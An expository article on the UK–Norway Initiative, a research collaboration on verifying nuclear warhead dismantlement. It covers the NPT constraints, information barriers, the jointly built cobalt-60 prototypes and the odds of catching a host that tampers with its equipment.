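# The UK–Norway Initiative on verifying nuclear warhead dismantlement

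## What dismantlement verification must prove and must hide

The UK–Norway Initiative is a research collaboration on how inspectors from one country can confirm that another country has dismantled a nuclear warhead, without learning how to build one themselves. It began in 2007 and was the first collaboration on this problem between a country with nuclear weapons, the United Kingdom, and a country without them, Norway. Government laboratories in both countries did most of the work. VERTIC, a London non-governmental organisation that specialises in checking compliance with treaties, took part as an independent observer.

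As background to the collaboration, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2010 VERTIC report by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, recounts that the British government surveyed existing verification arrangements in 2000. The government found international systems for detecting nuclear tests and for checking that states without nuclear weapons were not making any, but none for checking that a state with nuclear weapons was getting rid of them.

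### How a warhead comes apart

Most modern warheads work in two steps. In the first, a shell of high explosive around the pit, a sphere of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, detonates on all sides at once. This crushes the pit and sets off a fission reaction. In the second, that reaction ignites fusion fuel in a separate component, the secondary. (Simpler weapons, including the two that the United States dropped on Japan, have no secondary.) Engineers call the nuclear parts and explosives together the physics package. It sits inside the weapon's casing, which also carries the electronics for arming and firing and, on some bombs, a parachute and tail fins.

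The US Department of Energy and the British Ministry of Defence both consider a warhead dismantled once workers have separated its nuclear material from its explosives. The pit survives and could in principle go into another weapon. Deciding what to do with it, known as disposition, is a separate matter, and until then the pit has to stay in a store that inspectors can watch.

*NWS and NNWS*, a 2011 talk by Høibråten, a chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, divides dismantlement into four stages: temporary storage, removal of the physics package from the casing, separation of the physics package into its parts, and monitored storage. At Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States does this work, the two middle stages take place in different rooms, and a warhead takes between five days and three weeks to pass through. Pits then stay at Pantex in sealed steel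 containers, while the secondaries go to a plant in Tennessee. Cliff and colleagues describe a broadly similar sequence in Russia, though few details are public. Dismantlement is hard for an inspector to follow because one container goes in and several come out.

### What the treaty requires

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China.

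Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every party, with or without nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general disarmament under "strict and effective international control". Høibråten concludes from this that disarmament is as much Norway's concern as Britain's, and that some form of international verification is necessary.

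Articles I and II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), however, restrict assistance with nuclear weapons. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state may not make or acquire them and undertakes "not to seek or receive any assistance" in making them.

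An inspection therefore puts both sides at risk of a breach. If a British engineer leaves a drawing uncovered and a Norwegian inspector reads the dimensions of a pit from it, Britain may have given forbidden help and Norway may have received it. The inspector thus has a reason beyond courtesy to look away. Heireng and Enger (2010), in *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime*, also from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, hold that any inspection scheme that gives states like Norway an active part must satisfy both articles.

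How much the articles forbid is not fully settled. Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008), who wrote *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* while taking part in the British–Norwegian talks, asked whether an unintended leak counts as assistance, and whether facts about a weapon's non-nuclear parts count at all. They thought that on the strictest reading, the risk of admitting international inspectors would probably be too great. According to *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues 2012), a review that the Ministry of Defence requested from the scientists' group British Pugwash, many take the treaty to mean that inspectors may not pass on design information, but the UK and some other states hold that inspectors must not learn it at all. The treaty's text concerns help with making weapons and does not mention information, so the British position goes somewhat beyond it.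 The stricter rule is still attractive because inspectors cannot be made to forget what they learn.

Governments also keep some information about their weapons secret for national security, such as where the warheads are and how many are ready for use. They would do so even if the inspectors came from another nuclear-weapon state. Heireng and Enger want to distinguish this information from proliferation-sensitive information, which could help someone build a weapon. They argue that a government can reconsider its own security rules but cannot negotiate away the NPT. In practice, the British programme protected both kinds of information. Its planners considered "privileged inspectors" with access to classified information but ruled them out on national security grounds. After the attacks of September 2001, they also considered the threat from terrorists and wanted a method that would not disclose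 designs to anyone, of any nationality.

### Proving that the warhead is real

Inspectors must establish that the object in front of them is a real warhead, and they must keep track of it until its parts are in the monitored store. Tracking alone is not enough, because inspectors could follow a dummy perfectly through every stage without showing that a warhead had been dismantled.

The first difficulty, which specialists call the initialization problem, is establishing that the object entering the process is the genuine warhead the host declares it to be. Inspectors could confirm that the same object remained in custody throughout and still not know whether it was a warhead when it arrived.

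According to Heireng and Enger, a visiting inspector could not touch the warhead, see technical drawings, or learn exact weights or the amount or composition of the nuclear material inside. The host would have censored the weapon's paperwork and could have forged it. Persbo and Bjørningstad doubted that any scheme could give full proof under these conditions, because proof would require opening the weapon and comparing it with a reliable guide, which would reveal the design. They thought the parties to a treaty would have to accept some uncertainty.

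One way to reduce the risk of being shown a fake warhead is to start tracking weapons earlier. A 1997 US Department of Energy study, which Cliff and colleagues summarise, found it very difficult to tell whether an object arriving for dismantlement was genuine, and suggested that tracking might have to begin at the base where the military deployed or stored the weapon. The suggestion is plausible, since armed forces have little reason to keep dummies on working missiles, but following it would bring foreign inspectors onto operational bases.

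Heireng and Enger instead propose verifying the material a state gives up. If a state gives up enough weapons-grade material for one warhead, they argue, it can build one fewer, whatever shape the material was in. The British programme had settled on a similar standard. Its inspectors would seek reasonable confidence that a closed container held enough sufficiently pure uranium or plutonium that it probably contained some kind of nuclear weapon. This approach is more practical, but a state with spare plutonium could hand that over and keep the warhead. The method therefore protects a treaty that limits material much better than one that limits weapons.

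### Keeping track of it

The second job requires a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that nobody has swapped, opened or diverted the item. Election officials keep one for ballot boxes by fitting numbered seals and logging everyone who handles a box between the polling station and the count. Warhead verification uses similar tools: tags that identify each container, seals that show tampering, cameras, and detectors at the doors.

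The record is weakest during disassembly, because the British scheme keeps inspectors out of the room. Anderson and colleagues describe the scheme's safeguards. Inspectors search the empty room before and after for hidden routes by which someone could smuggle material in or out. The room has few entrances, each with monitors. Workers tag every container that goes in or comes out so that inspectors can match them. The seals may have to hold for months during some dismantlements and possibly for years in storage. British researchers reported in 2004 that the vulnerability of all these devices to tampering was a major concern.

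Inspectors can enter the building only through managed access, the planning and procedures by which a host admits people without security clearance to a sensitive site. At a weapons plant, the host would escort visitors, cover equipment and limit what they may carry. Persbo and Bjørningstad saw that such precautions could easily backfire, because an inspector can't tell whether a door is kept shut to protect a secret or to hide a warhead.

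### Why inspectors see only a light

If inspectors cannot look inside the container, they can measure the radiation that comes out of it. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, and weapons material also gives off neutrons. Some of this radiation passes through the casing and the container wall.

A warhead's gamma radiation carries too much information. Each isotope (a variety of an element, such as plutonium-239 or plutonium-240) emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector that counts the rays at each energy produces a spectrum, a graph whose peaks identify the isotopes and whose relative heights show their proportions. The explosive and casing around the pit absorb some of the rays, generally more of the lower-energy ones than the higher-energy ones, so the gaps in the spectrum give clues about those materials too. Heireng and Enger explain that an observer with a complete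 set of readings could estimate the composition, shape and weight of the nuclear material and learn something about the parts surrounding it.

Between 2000 and 2003, staff of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which maintains the UK's warheads, measured several types of British warhead, including the Trident warhead then in service. They found that fairly simple instruments could detect the nuclear material from outside. In some cases, better instruments let them estimate its mass and aspects of its geometry, and they warned that someone might be able to work out the design from the raw data.

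In July 1989 a team of American scientists, acting privately and against their government's wishes, took such readings openly. They placed a detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and recorded the full gamma spectrum for some twenty minutes. The spectrum showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and indicated how far the Soviets had enriched the uranium and that it had previously been in a reactor. According to Cliff and colleagues, most analysts think this one reading gave away no sensitive design information. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, suggested that a series of readings at different distances could have revealed some, such as the spacing between the weapon's two stages. A single spectrum may therefore be tolerable between two nuclear-weapon states, which already know how to build warheads, but Norway is not a nuclear-weapon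 state.

The usual remedy is an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that measures the secret object and shows only an agreed, unclassified result. A shop could check ages in the same way, with a machine that reads a customer's passport and shows a green light if the customer is over eighteen, without revealing a name or date of birth to the shopkeeper. For a warhead, the detector records a full spectrum hidden from the inspector, a computer compares it with agreed properties, called attributes, and the inspector sees only whether the object passed or failed.

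But the barrier that produces the green light is, as Høibråten put it, "only as good as the level of trust placed in it". A host that builds the barrier could include a hidden switch that turns the light green for a lump of scrap, and inspectors who build it could make it secretly store the spectrum for them to take home. Inspectors must therefore confirm that the equipment is genuine and reports correctly, which is called equipment authentication, while the host must confirm that it is safe and leaks nothing, which is called equipment certification. These checks conflict because British planners assumed that the host would have to supply all the equipment, if only to meet its safety rules for rooms containing explosives, and because once a device has measured a real warhead, the host has good reason to stop inspectors from taking it away and opening it.

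### Field Test 34 and the Trilateral Initiative

The United States had measured the conflict between proof and secrecy in 1967, in an exercise called Field Test 34. American officers stood in for Soviet inspectors at four weapons plants and tried to tell 40 real weapons from 32 fakes. With the least access they judged 48 per cent of the objects correctly, while calling every object real would have scored 56 per cent. With the most access they reached 80 per cent. The last increase in access, which added X-ray plates of the weapons, raised the score by only five percentage points, but the number of classified items on view during the weapon inspections rose from 6 to 58. The test also showed that a host could falsify results in laboratories it controlled. The inspectors caught only seven of 187 falsified analyses of uranium and plutonium, some of which the organisers had altered by adjusting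 a measuring device remotely, and they caught most of those seven because equipment malfunctioned or staff made mistakes.

The Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002 brought the information barrier to prominence. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sought a way for the agency to monitor surplus weapons material. They concluded that every available method would reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so they chose a pass/fail test of three attributes: that plutonium is present, that it contains no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 (the mark of weapons-grade metal), and that its mass exceeds a minimum agreed for each facility. Their experts demonstrated a prototype. The parties did not attempt to show that an object was, or came from, a warhead, so the initialization problem remained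 unsolved. They also did not settle how inspectors could trust the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the two states' review might take eighteen months. They thought it more workable for the states to build several copies, from which the agency would take one away to examine and keep the rest under seal.

No non-nuclear-weapon state had helped design any of this. The inspectors of 1967 were American, and although most IAEA members have no nuclear weapons, the agency negotiated with Washington and Moscow as an institution. Those discussing information barriers were largely government scientists in the nuclear-weapon states, who published comparatively little. When Cliff and colleagues wrote in 2010, the Trilateral Initiative's final report and technical annexes were still confidential, so a government in Norway's position could not have checked the design even on paper.

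## 2005–2007: how the collaboration began and its non-proliferation rules

Britain had studied verification for years before it worked with Norway. In its Strategic Defence Review of July 1998, the new Labour government confirmed that the country would keep nuclear weapons and commissioned an 18-month study of how to verify reductions in them. The resulting AWE report, *Confidence, Security and Verification* (2000), proposed a research programme. British diplomats announced the programme, funded by the Ministry of Defence, at the NPT Review Conference that May.

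Britain also began working on verification with the United States in 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017). Because the United States already knew how to build warheads, this work could not show whether a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could take part in verification.

### The British programme, 1998–2005

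Staff at AWE spent most of the first three years on the initialization problem, which they called authentication and expected to be the hardest part. Besides Trident, they had two recently retired types to work on. The WE177 was carried by the air force as a bomb and by the navy as a depth charge, and Chevaline was the warhead of the submarine-launched Polaris missile.

The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2003), the first of three progress papers for NPT meetings, reports that the staff took readings of warheads and their separated parts, mostly in containers. For Chevaline, they also took readings through metal doors and earth-covered stores. They could tell how many warheads a container held, but often had to bring the detector within a few metres.

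The next paper, the United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2004), describes a comparison of three pits, two of the same type and one of another. The two matching pits gave identical gamma-ray readings, within the limits of the measurement, and the third gave a different one. This suggests that inspectors could check warheads against a template, a stored reading from a known example, without anyone having to interpret the reading. Inspectors would still have to believe that the template came from a real weapon, so the method doesn't solve the initialization problem.

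While workers were dismantling Chevaline warheads, AWE sampled the air in the building and wiped the surfaces of containers and warheads. The samples contained traces of materials used in the warhead, even though the workers handled the fissile parts inside sealed glove boxes. In another trial, staff placed a metal foil near a plutonium component, and neutrons from the plutonium made the foil measurably radioactive. In theory, inspectors could use the same effect in a warhead's metal parts to work out the weapon's age and compare it with the host's declaration.

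In May 2002 AWE rehearsed an inspection at Burghfield, where it assembles and dismantles warheads, with participants playing inspectors who had no security clearance. Cliff and colleagues report that the organisers found "considerable operational impact and security implications" but still thought that Britain should accommodate such inspections wherever possible. The government had already been rehearsing inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention at its nuclear sites since the early 1990s, and its 1991 policy was to let chemical weapons inspectors into every building at AWE. The host would control their access throughout and, because of Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would release nothing about warhead design.

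These rehearsals could show whether a weapons plant would cope with visitors, but they were much less useful for judging whether a foreign visitor would be convinced, because the people playing the visitors did not represent foreign governments with interests at stake.

British researchers followed up their earlier warning by trying to work out warhead designs from the instruments' readings. By the time of the United Kingdom's final paper, *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2005), they had concluded that some of the instruments would need an information barrier.

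The researchers also sketched a way to replace evidence that a host would refuse to give. They distinguished evidence that identifies an object from evidence that supports the identification. They compared this to a jar of coffee, where the label identifies the contents and an unbroken foil seal makes the label more believable. If a host will not allow a camera over a lathe that shapes weapon components, inspectors could instead monitor the lathe's electricity use, which would show when it ran and for how long, but not what it cut. Inspectors might accept several weaker pieces of evidence like this in place of one intrusive one. The researchers did not offer a formula for how many would be enough, which is a matter of judgement.

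### The offer of 2005 and Britain's motives

The final paper's invitation to other countries appears in its last sentence, where the government undertook to explore "the possibility of some collaboration" but did not mention states without nuclear weapons. British delegates went further at the Review Conference in May 2005 and invited other governments to approach them. Des Browne, who became Defence Secretary a year later, described the paper in his preface to the report by Cliff and colleagues as an unprecedented offer to work with a non-nuclear-weapon state, though the published wording is much vaguer.

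The conference ended without an agreed final document. Many governments thought the nuclear-weapon states had lost interest in disarming, which Browne gives as one reason for the failure. He says he and Margaret Beckett, the Foreign Secretary, wanted to repair the treaty. He also says the nuclear-weapon states "needed to be seen to push forward on disarmament" to unite other countries against proliferation. In June 2007 Beckett told a conference in Washington that she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory".

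Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, also details a less flattering explanation, that ministers could point to the verification research when they tried to win over sceptics in their own party. Labour had long been divided over nuclear weapons and had once badly lost an election on a promise to give them up. In December 2006 the government published a White Paper that recommended keeping them, extending the life of the Trident missile and starting design work on new submarines. Parliament approved it in March 2007 by a majority of 248, but only with Conservative support, because more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against the government. Over the same months, the government was looking for foreign partners for the research.

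The vote can't have prompted the research, because AWE had been measuring warheads for years by then and Britain had invited partners nineteen months before the White Paper. The political explanation doesn't depend on the vote alone, though, because in its 1998 review Britain had already both decided to keep the weapons and promised to study how to verify their removal.

Plant, who directed nuclear policy research at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, calls the political reasoning "rather cynical" and thinks it was undoubtedly significant but not the whole truth. He argues that Browne, Beckett and Prime Minister Tony Blair were not committed enthusiasts for nuclear deterrence and made a hard choice with some reluctance. Browne did co-write a newspaper article in 2013 arguing that Trident was no longer key to Britain's security.

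This is fair evidence of what the ministers felt, but little evidence of what they wanted the research to achieve. Judging by the dates alone, party politics seems to explain why ministers gave the work such prominence better than it explains why scientists were doing it. Plant and others later took up the separate question of whether the work went on to serve disarmament.

### Norway's interest

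Norway's government had its own concerns about the NPT. It led a group of seven countries, with and without nuclear weapons, that sought agreement on strengthening the treaty. Its foreign ministry also sponsored a project at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus*, which held a workshop in October 2007.

In a working paper for a 2007 NPT meeting, Norway urged negotiations on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons and wanted the treaty to include verification. It acknowledged concerns that verification "may be less than perfect" but pointed to the considerable experience built up over the years. BASIC (2018), a nuclear disarmament think tank, describes the partnership with Britain as another example of Norway looking for new ways past the obstacles to disarmament.

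*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a joint paper by Norway and the United Kingdom for that year's Review Conference, gives the most specific statement of Norwegian interest. The Norwegian researchers wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could help increase confidence that a nuclear-armed country was disarming. This aim was narrower than persuading Britain to disarm, and laboratories could pursue it.

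Norway was also a NATO ally of Britain, which presumably made the partnership easier to arrange. But the alliance makes Norway a weak test of whether states without nuclear weapons would trust the results, because a government that suspected Britain of bad faith would be harder to satisfy.

### The Norwegian peer review

In 2006 Norway set up a study group of arms control experts from several of its research institutions. As a first step towards working together, the group reviewed the British research and produced two discussion papers, both dated 2007. James Acton wrote one on information barriers from the perspective of a state without nuclear weapons. Andreas Persbo and Morten Bremer-Maerli wrote the other on the three British progress papers. Cliff and colleagues summarise both.

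The reviewers called the British papers "valuable and timely" but criticised their approach. They found the work somewhat fragmented and "in part driven by a technological opportunism". They thought the British researchers had at times started with the technologies available, instead of working out what a verification scheme needed and then looking for technologies to provide it.

The charge is partly justified. The 2004 paper describes cameras, barcodes and radiation detectors at doors, all of which AWE already used to run its own plant. In it, British officials admitted that they could not assume such systems would meet a treaty's requirements. The 2005 paper discusses satellite images, aircraft carrying gamma-ray detectors and changes in the chlorophyll of plants growing near a factory, but contains little about how small a violation inspectors would need to detect. But the British had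 presented the programme as a survey of possible techniques, and by 2005 they had themselves concluded that they needed "a more focused approach".

The reviewers also thought that the British papers, which discussed staff mainly as a security risk, neglected people. They wanted research on how inspectors might misuse an instrument or misunderstand the purpose of an inspection, and on how the two sides might come to trust each other by working together.

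The paper on information barriers raised a more basic objection, that governments without nuclear weapons might distrust the results of even a perfectly working barrier because they had not helped develop it. The group concluded that it was "extremely important" to involve such governments early. It also proposed that Britain and Norway investigate how a non-nuclear-weapon state could help manufacture the equipment.

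A barrier would also have to detect cheating by the host. The group described two methods. The host could remove some of the fissile material before the inspection and present an incomplete warhead, which the group called a defect. Or it could present a spoof, an object built to give off the same radiation as a warhead. A host could also combine the two by taking material out of a real warhead and adding parts that disguise the loss.

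These possibilities place different requirements on the instrument. A barrier that checks only whether plutonium is present would pass a warhead from which the host had removed most of it. To detect the removal, the barrier has to estimate how much plutonium is there, and somebody must first decide how large a loss matters. The group raised that question but did not answer it. A spoof is harder to plan for because, as British researchers had noted in 2005, nobody can know its radiation signature in advance. They responded by combining several kinds of sensor, so that a fake would have to fool all of them.

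The Norwegian reviewers, by contrast, thought governments would more readily accept a technology that was simple, familiar and passive, and that could not reveal classified information. A passive instrument records the radiation an object gives off by itself, while an active one fires X-rays or neutrons into the object and records what comes out. The reviewers also wanted inspectors to be able to take equipment apart completely to see how it worked, and asked whether inspectors could get enough assurance without any high-technology barrier.

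British researchers had tried X-rays because some warhead materials, such as beryllium and deuterium, give off no radiation that a passive detector can easily recognise. A single passive detector is easier for inspectors to check, but it reveals less about the object and gives a cheat fewer tests to pass. The Norwegian preference makes sense if the greatest danger is that inspectors will not believe the instrument, but the British approach is better if it is a clever fake. The partners later built something close to what the reviewers had asked for.

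### Who took part and what they set out to do

In late 2006 the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, the British Ministry of Defence and VERTIC began to arrange a technical exchange. Early in 2007 a larger group met and agreed that the two countries could work together using only unclassified information.

The British members were the Ministry of Defence, which sponsored the research, and AWE, which had the warhead expertise. Norway had no equivalent of AWE and brought in four organisations: the Radiation Protection Authority; the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment; the Institute for Energy Technology, which ran the country's research reactors; and NORSAR, a seismology centre known for detecting nuclear tests. A joint British–Norwegian team planned the exercises. Engineers at AWE, the Defence Research Establishment and the Institute for Energy Technology built the information barriers.

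VERTIC, the observer, was independent in that neither government controlled it, but it had helped to start the exchange. Persbo, who co-wrote the review of the British papers, was a senior researcher there by 2008. In 2010 VERTIC's funders included the foreign ministries of both countries and the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, although the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for its report on the Initiative. VERTIC's account is the fullest available from outside the two governments and is candid about many of the difficulties, but VERTIC took part in the project it describes.

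The partners gave themselves three objectives:

- to create scenarios in which British and Norwegian participants could explore the verification of nuclear arms control without a risk of proliferation;
- to help a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state understand the issues that the other faces;
- to promote discussion of how a non-nuclear-weapon state could be involved in verification.

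The partners chose two projects, one on information barriers and one on managed access, and planned to combine them in an exercise. They did not promise to produce a system ready for use on a real warhead, and Britain did not commit to letting Norwegians verify the dismantlement of one.

### The precautions

Articles I and II applied to the research as much as they would to a real inspection, because a Norwegian scientist could learn about warheads as easily in a planning meeting as in a weapons plant. The partners therefore adopted precautions, most of which made the work less like the inspections it was meant to prepare for.

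Each country assessed its own role against Articles I and II at the start and throughout the work. The repeated assessments guarded against a gradual move from harmless questions to sensitive ones. They took up planning time but did not in themselves make the exercises less realistic. They also left each government to judge its own compliance.

All exchanges had to be unclassified, which removed the most obvious risk, that someone would hand over a secret document or describe a secret component. It also meant that AWE could not share its most relevant knowledge. British officials had said in 2003 that they could not fully reveal the detailed conclusions of their warhead measurements. Norwegian engineers therefore had to help design an instrument without seeing real readings from the objects it was meant to measure.

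For the exercises, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear-weapon state and host, and Britain played the inspecting country without nuclear weapons. If British experts had played the hosts, a Norwegian inspector might have learned which parts of the process were sensitive by noticing which requests they refused. Norwegian hosts had no warhead secrets to give away. The swap also let each side see the problem from the other's position, which served the partners' second objective.

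The role swap probably reduced the exercises' realism more than any other precaution. The Norwegians could not know which steps in dismantling a warhead most needed protection, so, as Cliff and colleagues observe, they protected what they judged most worth protecting. The British inspectors came from a country that builds warheads and could recognise things that would mean nothing to a real inspector from a non-nuclear-weapon state. One purpose of the project was to find out how much confidence such a state could have in the process, but in the exercises of 2008 and 2009 British players had to make that judgement.

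The partners held the exercises at a real nuclear site in Norway, which they made to look like a weapons laboratory. This kept Norwegian participants away from British weapons buildings, where they might have noticed equipment, layouts or working routines. But the site had no warhead production to interrupt and no habits of secrecy formed over decades of work on real weapons. The 2002 rehearsal at Burghfield had shown how much an inspection could disrupt a working weapons plant, and the Norwegian site could reproduce only part of that disruption.

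The object the inspectors followed contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal used in industry and medicine, instead of plutonium. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, a note of March 2010, explains that this substitution let participants discuss all the technical problems freely. The cobalt source held no weapon secrets, whereas *Arms Control Verification*, a paper on AWE's research, says that a weapon component can reveal them through its size, shape and mass as well as its material.

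Cobalt-60 is much easier to recognise than plutonium because it emits gamma rays mainly at two well-known energies, whereas plutonium produces a crowded spectrum. Identifying cobalt shows that a barrier's basic design works, but not that the barrier can tell weapons-grade plutonium from other plutonium. Nor does it show that the barrier can keep a real warhead's spectrum secret, because cobalt's spectrum isn't secret.

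Finally, to avoid reproducing a British plant, the planners based the mock laboratory on a generic model of a weapons facility, made up of simple units that any country's weapons complex might have. The United Kingdom had outlined such a model in 2005, with common functions such as receiving, storing and machining material and disposing of waste. The two sides could use the model to discuss how a warhead might move through a building without revealing how one moves through the British plant at Burghfield. But the model lacked the awkward doors, shared corridors and neighbouring work of real plants, which often determine what inspectors can see. British officials had warned in 2004 that a generic solution was unlikely to suit every inspection.

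The partners also opened the arrangement to outside scrutiny. VERTIC observed the planning, which was easier to arrange because the exchange was unclassified. From 2009 the partners presented their work at NPT meetings, and in their joint 2010 paper they described their precautions to the treaty's other members. A government that suspected a breach of Article I or II could examine and challenge these measures, but it would still have had to trust the two countries' account of what their scientists had said to each other. BASIC records that the international community received the scheme with "great interest".

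## 2007–2009: the first jointly designed information barrier

In 2007 the partners began work on an information barrier that they wanted to be robust, simple and fairly cheap. *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009), prepared for an NPT meeting in May 2009, sets out the project's starting assumptions. The partners assumed that the two sides would trust a barrier only if they had developed it together, and that complex equipment and software would be hard to authenticate. Even if engineers could authenticate them, they would struggle to prove it to non-technical decision-makers. The partners therefore tried to keep the machine as simple as they could.

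### The case for joint design

Inspectors using an information barrier see only a coloured light, so they can't check the raw readings as they could with an ordinary instrument. They can't spot a peak in the wrong place or suspiciously regular readings, so their confidence has to come from knowing how the machine works. For this reason Norway and the United Kingdom called joint design "essential". Cliff and colleagues thought the country without nuclear weapons would need a direct part in designing the barrier, manufacturing it and approving it for use.

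Joint design also gives inspectors a specification to check the equipment against. The UK Ministry of Defence wanted both sides to agree on a specification and to agree that any equipment met it. Engineers who helped write the specification know what each part is for, and can ask about a part that seems to have no purpose. In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom recommended that such a specification cover the data to collect, the analysis to perform and every aspect of the hardware and software.

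Even when inspectors know the design, they need a way to check the particular machine in front of them, because a host could put different electronics in an identical case.

The trust would not automatically extend to other countries either. A government outside the project could study the finished design but would still be relying on British and Norwegian engineers. The project could show that joint design was possible, but not that it was necessary, because the partners assumed from the start that only joint development would work and did not compare it with an alternative, such as a barrier from a third country.

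Cliff and colleagues describe the first barrier as a "proof of concept", meant mainly to test whether the two countries could design and manufacture such a system together. Reistad (2016), then at the Institute for Energy Technology, similarly said in his talk *Disarmament Verification* that the purpose was to understand how to build and maintain joint confidence in the equipment. In 2010, the Ministry of Defence had described a more ambitious aim, to develop a tool to verify that an item matched the host's declaration. The first machines could recognise only cobalt, so they fit the more modest description better.

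### From gamma ray to coloured light

A host might declare several attributes of a warhead's nuclear material: its presence, isotopic composition, mass and age. Reistad and colleagues expected the host to usually declare a minimum rather than an exact figure. They started with presence alone, using cobalt-60 in place of plutonium.

The barrier had two main parts, an electronic unit and a detector containing a germanium crystal. When a gamma ray deposits its energy in the crystal, it releases a proportional electric charge, so the size of each electrical pulse indicates the ray's energy. Cobalt-60 emits gamma rays mainly at energies of 1,173 and 1,332 kiloelectronvolts.

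A germanium detector can typically separate gamma rays about two kiloelectronvolts apart at these energies. The cheaper sodium iodide detector blurs each line across several tens of kiloelectronvolts, so inspectors using one might mistake another source with nearby lines for cobalt. The partners chose germanium because its sharper measurement gave more confidence in the result and would be harder to fool. But a sharper spectrum of a real warhead contains more design information, so any leak from the barrier would be more serious.

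The electronic unit recorded the energies of the gamma rays and used software to check whether they matched the declared material. If they did, a green light came on. A red light meant that the material was either absent or present in too small a quantity, and the inspectors could not tell which. This could be awkward for a host with a genuine warhead, since a weak signal would look the same as an empty container.

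As soon as the light came on, the unit deleted everything it had recorded. Deletion protects the host, but if the two sides disagree about the result, they cannot review the data and can only measure again, with the same machine or another one.

At first, the partners limited the joint project to the unit that processed the detector's signal, leaving out the detector and its supporting electronics. This made the task manageable but left an obvious way to cheat. A host could hide a small circuit in the detector that produced pulses of the right sizes for cobalt. The jointly designed unit, though untouched, would then correctly process false data and show a green light. Inspectors would therefore have to authenticate the detector as carefully as the unit.

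### Two machines from one design

The partners built two prototypes to the same design, with AWE building one in the United Kingdom and the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment building the other in Norway. This gave each country direct experience of turning the design into hardware. A country in Norway's position could also keep such a machine as a reference and compare a host's equipment with it.

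In May and June 2009 the partners tested both prototypes under an agreed programme, then used both successfully in the inspection exercise in Norway that June. They completed a second jointly agreed system in 2010, according to a UK-Norway Initiative presentation (2012).

Agreeing on the tests beforehand was sensible, because it stopped either side from choosing only the tests its own machine would pass. But functional tests are poor at detecting deliberate tampering. A machine with a hidden switch would pass all of them as long as the switch was off, so inspectors have to open the machine to find the switch.

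### Modules that inspectors could take away

The partners built the electronic unit from standard commercial components and designed it so that inspectors could easily check for unauthorised changes. Inspectors can buy the same components and compare them with the host's, which they could not do with parts made specially by a weapons laboratory. Tampering is still possible, because a modern chip can contain far more circuitry than a simple instrument needs, and a well-resourced state could alter one without changing how it looks. This was another reason to avoid complicated computing.

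The system ran on batteries and was light enough to carry into the field. The partners emphasised this portability, but battery power also removes the need for a mains cable, through which data could in principle leak out of the room.

They also made the unit modular, so that the host could easily swap parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and could then examine the original thoroughly for alterations. The removed module would have recorded nothing about a warhead, so the host would have much less reason to object if the inspectors dismantled it.

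The procedure discourages cheating because the host does not know in advance which modules the inspectors will ask for. However, the host supplies the spares. If it also chooses which spare to fit, it can start with an honest module, wait for the inspectors to ask for it and then install a tampered one. The inspectors therefore need to choose the spare too, from a stock the host has already handed over.

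After the measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the one that processed the data. Norway and the United Kingdom did not explain the exception in their 2010 paper, but the likely reason is that this module had handled the secret spectrum and might still hold traces of it.

This gap is serious because the data-processing module determines which light comes on, so a dishonest host would gain the most from altering it. It is also the only part that inspectors could never check afterwards, and the host might program it to erase the evidence of tampering along with the data. Inspectors have to rely on examining identical copies of the module and on having chosen at random which copy to use.

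### How much random selection helps

A simple calculation illustrates how much protection this gives. It does not describe a procedure that the partners carried out with the barrier.

Suppose the host supplies 10 identical units and has tampered with k of them. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement. They then choose three of the remaining nine at random and examine them, and their examination always finds tampering if it is there. The host succeeds only if the inspectors use a tampered unit and all three of the units they examine are clean. The probability is:

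(k/10) × C(10−k, 3) / C(9, 3)

C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three units from n. The chance that the inspectors use a tampered unit is k/10. If they do, 10−k of the other nine units are clean, and the rest of the formula is the chance that all three examined units are clean. With two tampered units, for example, the host's chance is 2/10 × 56/84, or 13.3 per cent.

| Units tampered with | Host succeeds | Inspectors find tampering | Clean unit used, tampering not found |
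|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.1% |

The host does best by tampering with two units, but the inspectors are still four times as likely to catch it as to be fooled. Whether those odds would deter a government depends on what it stands to lose. A host might take the risk if it expected to pass off an altered circuit board as a manufacturing fault.

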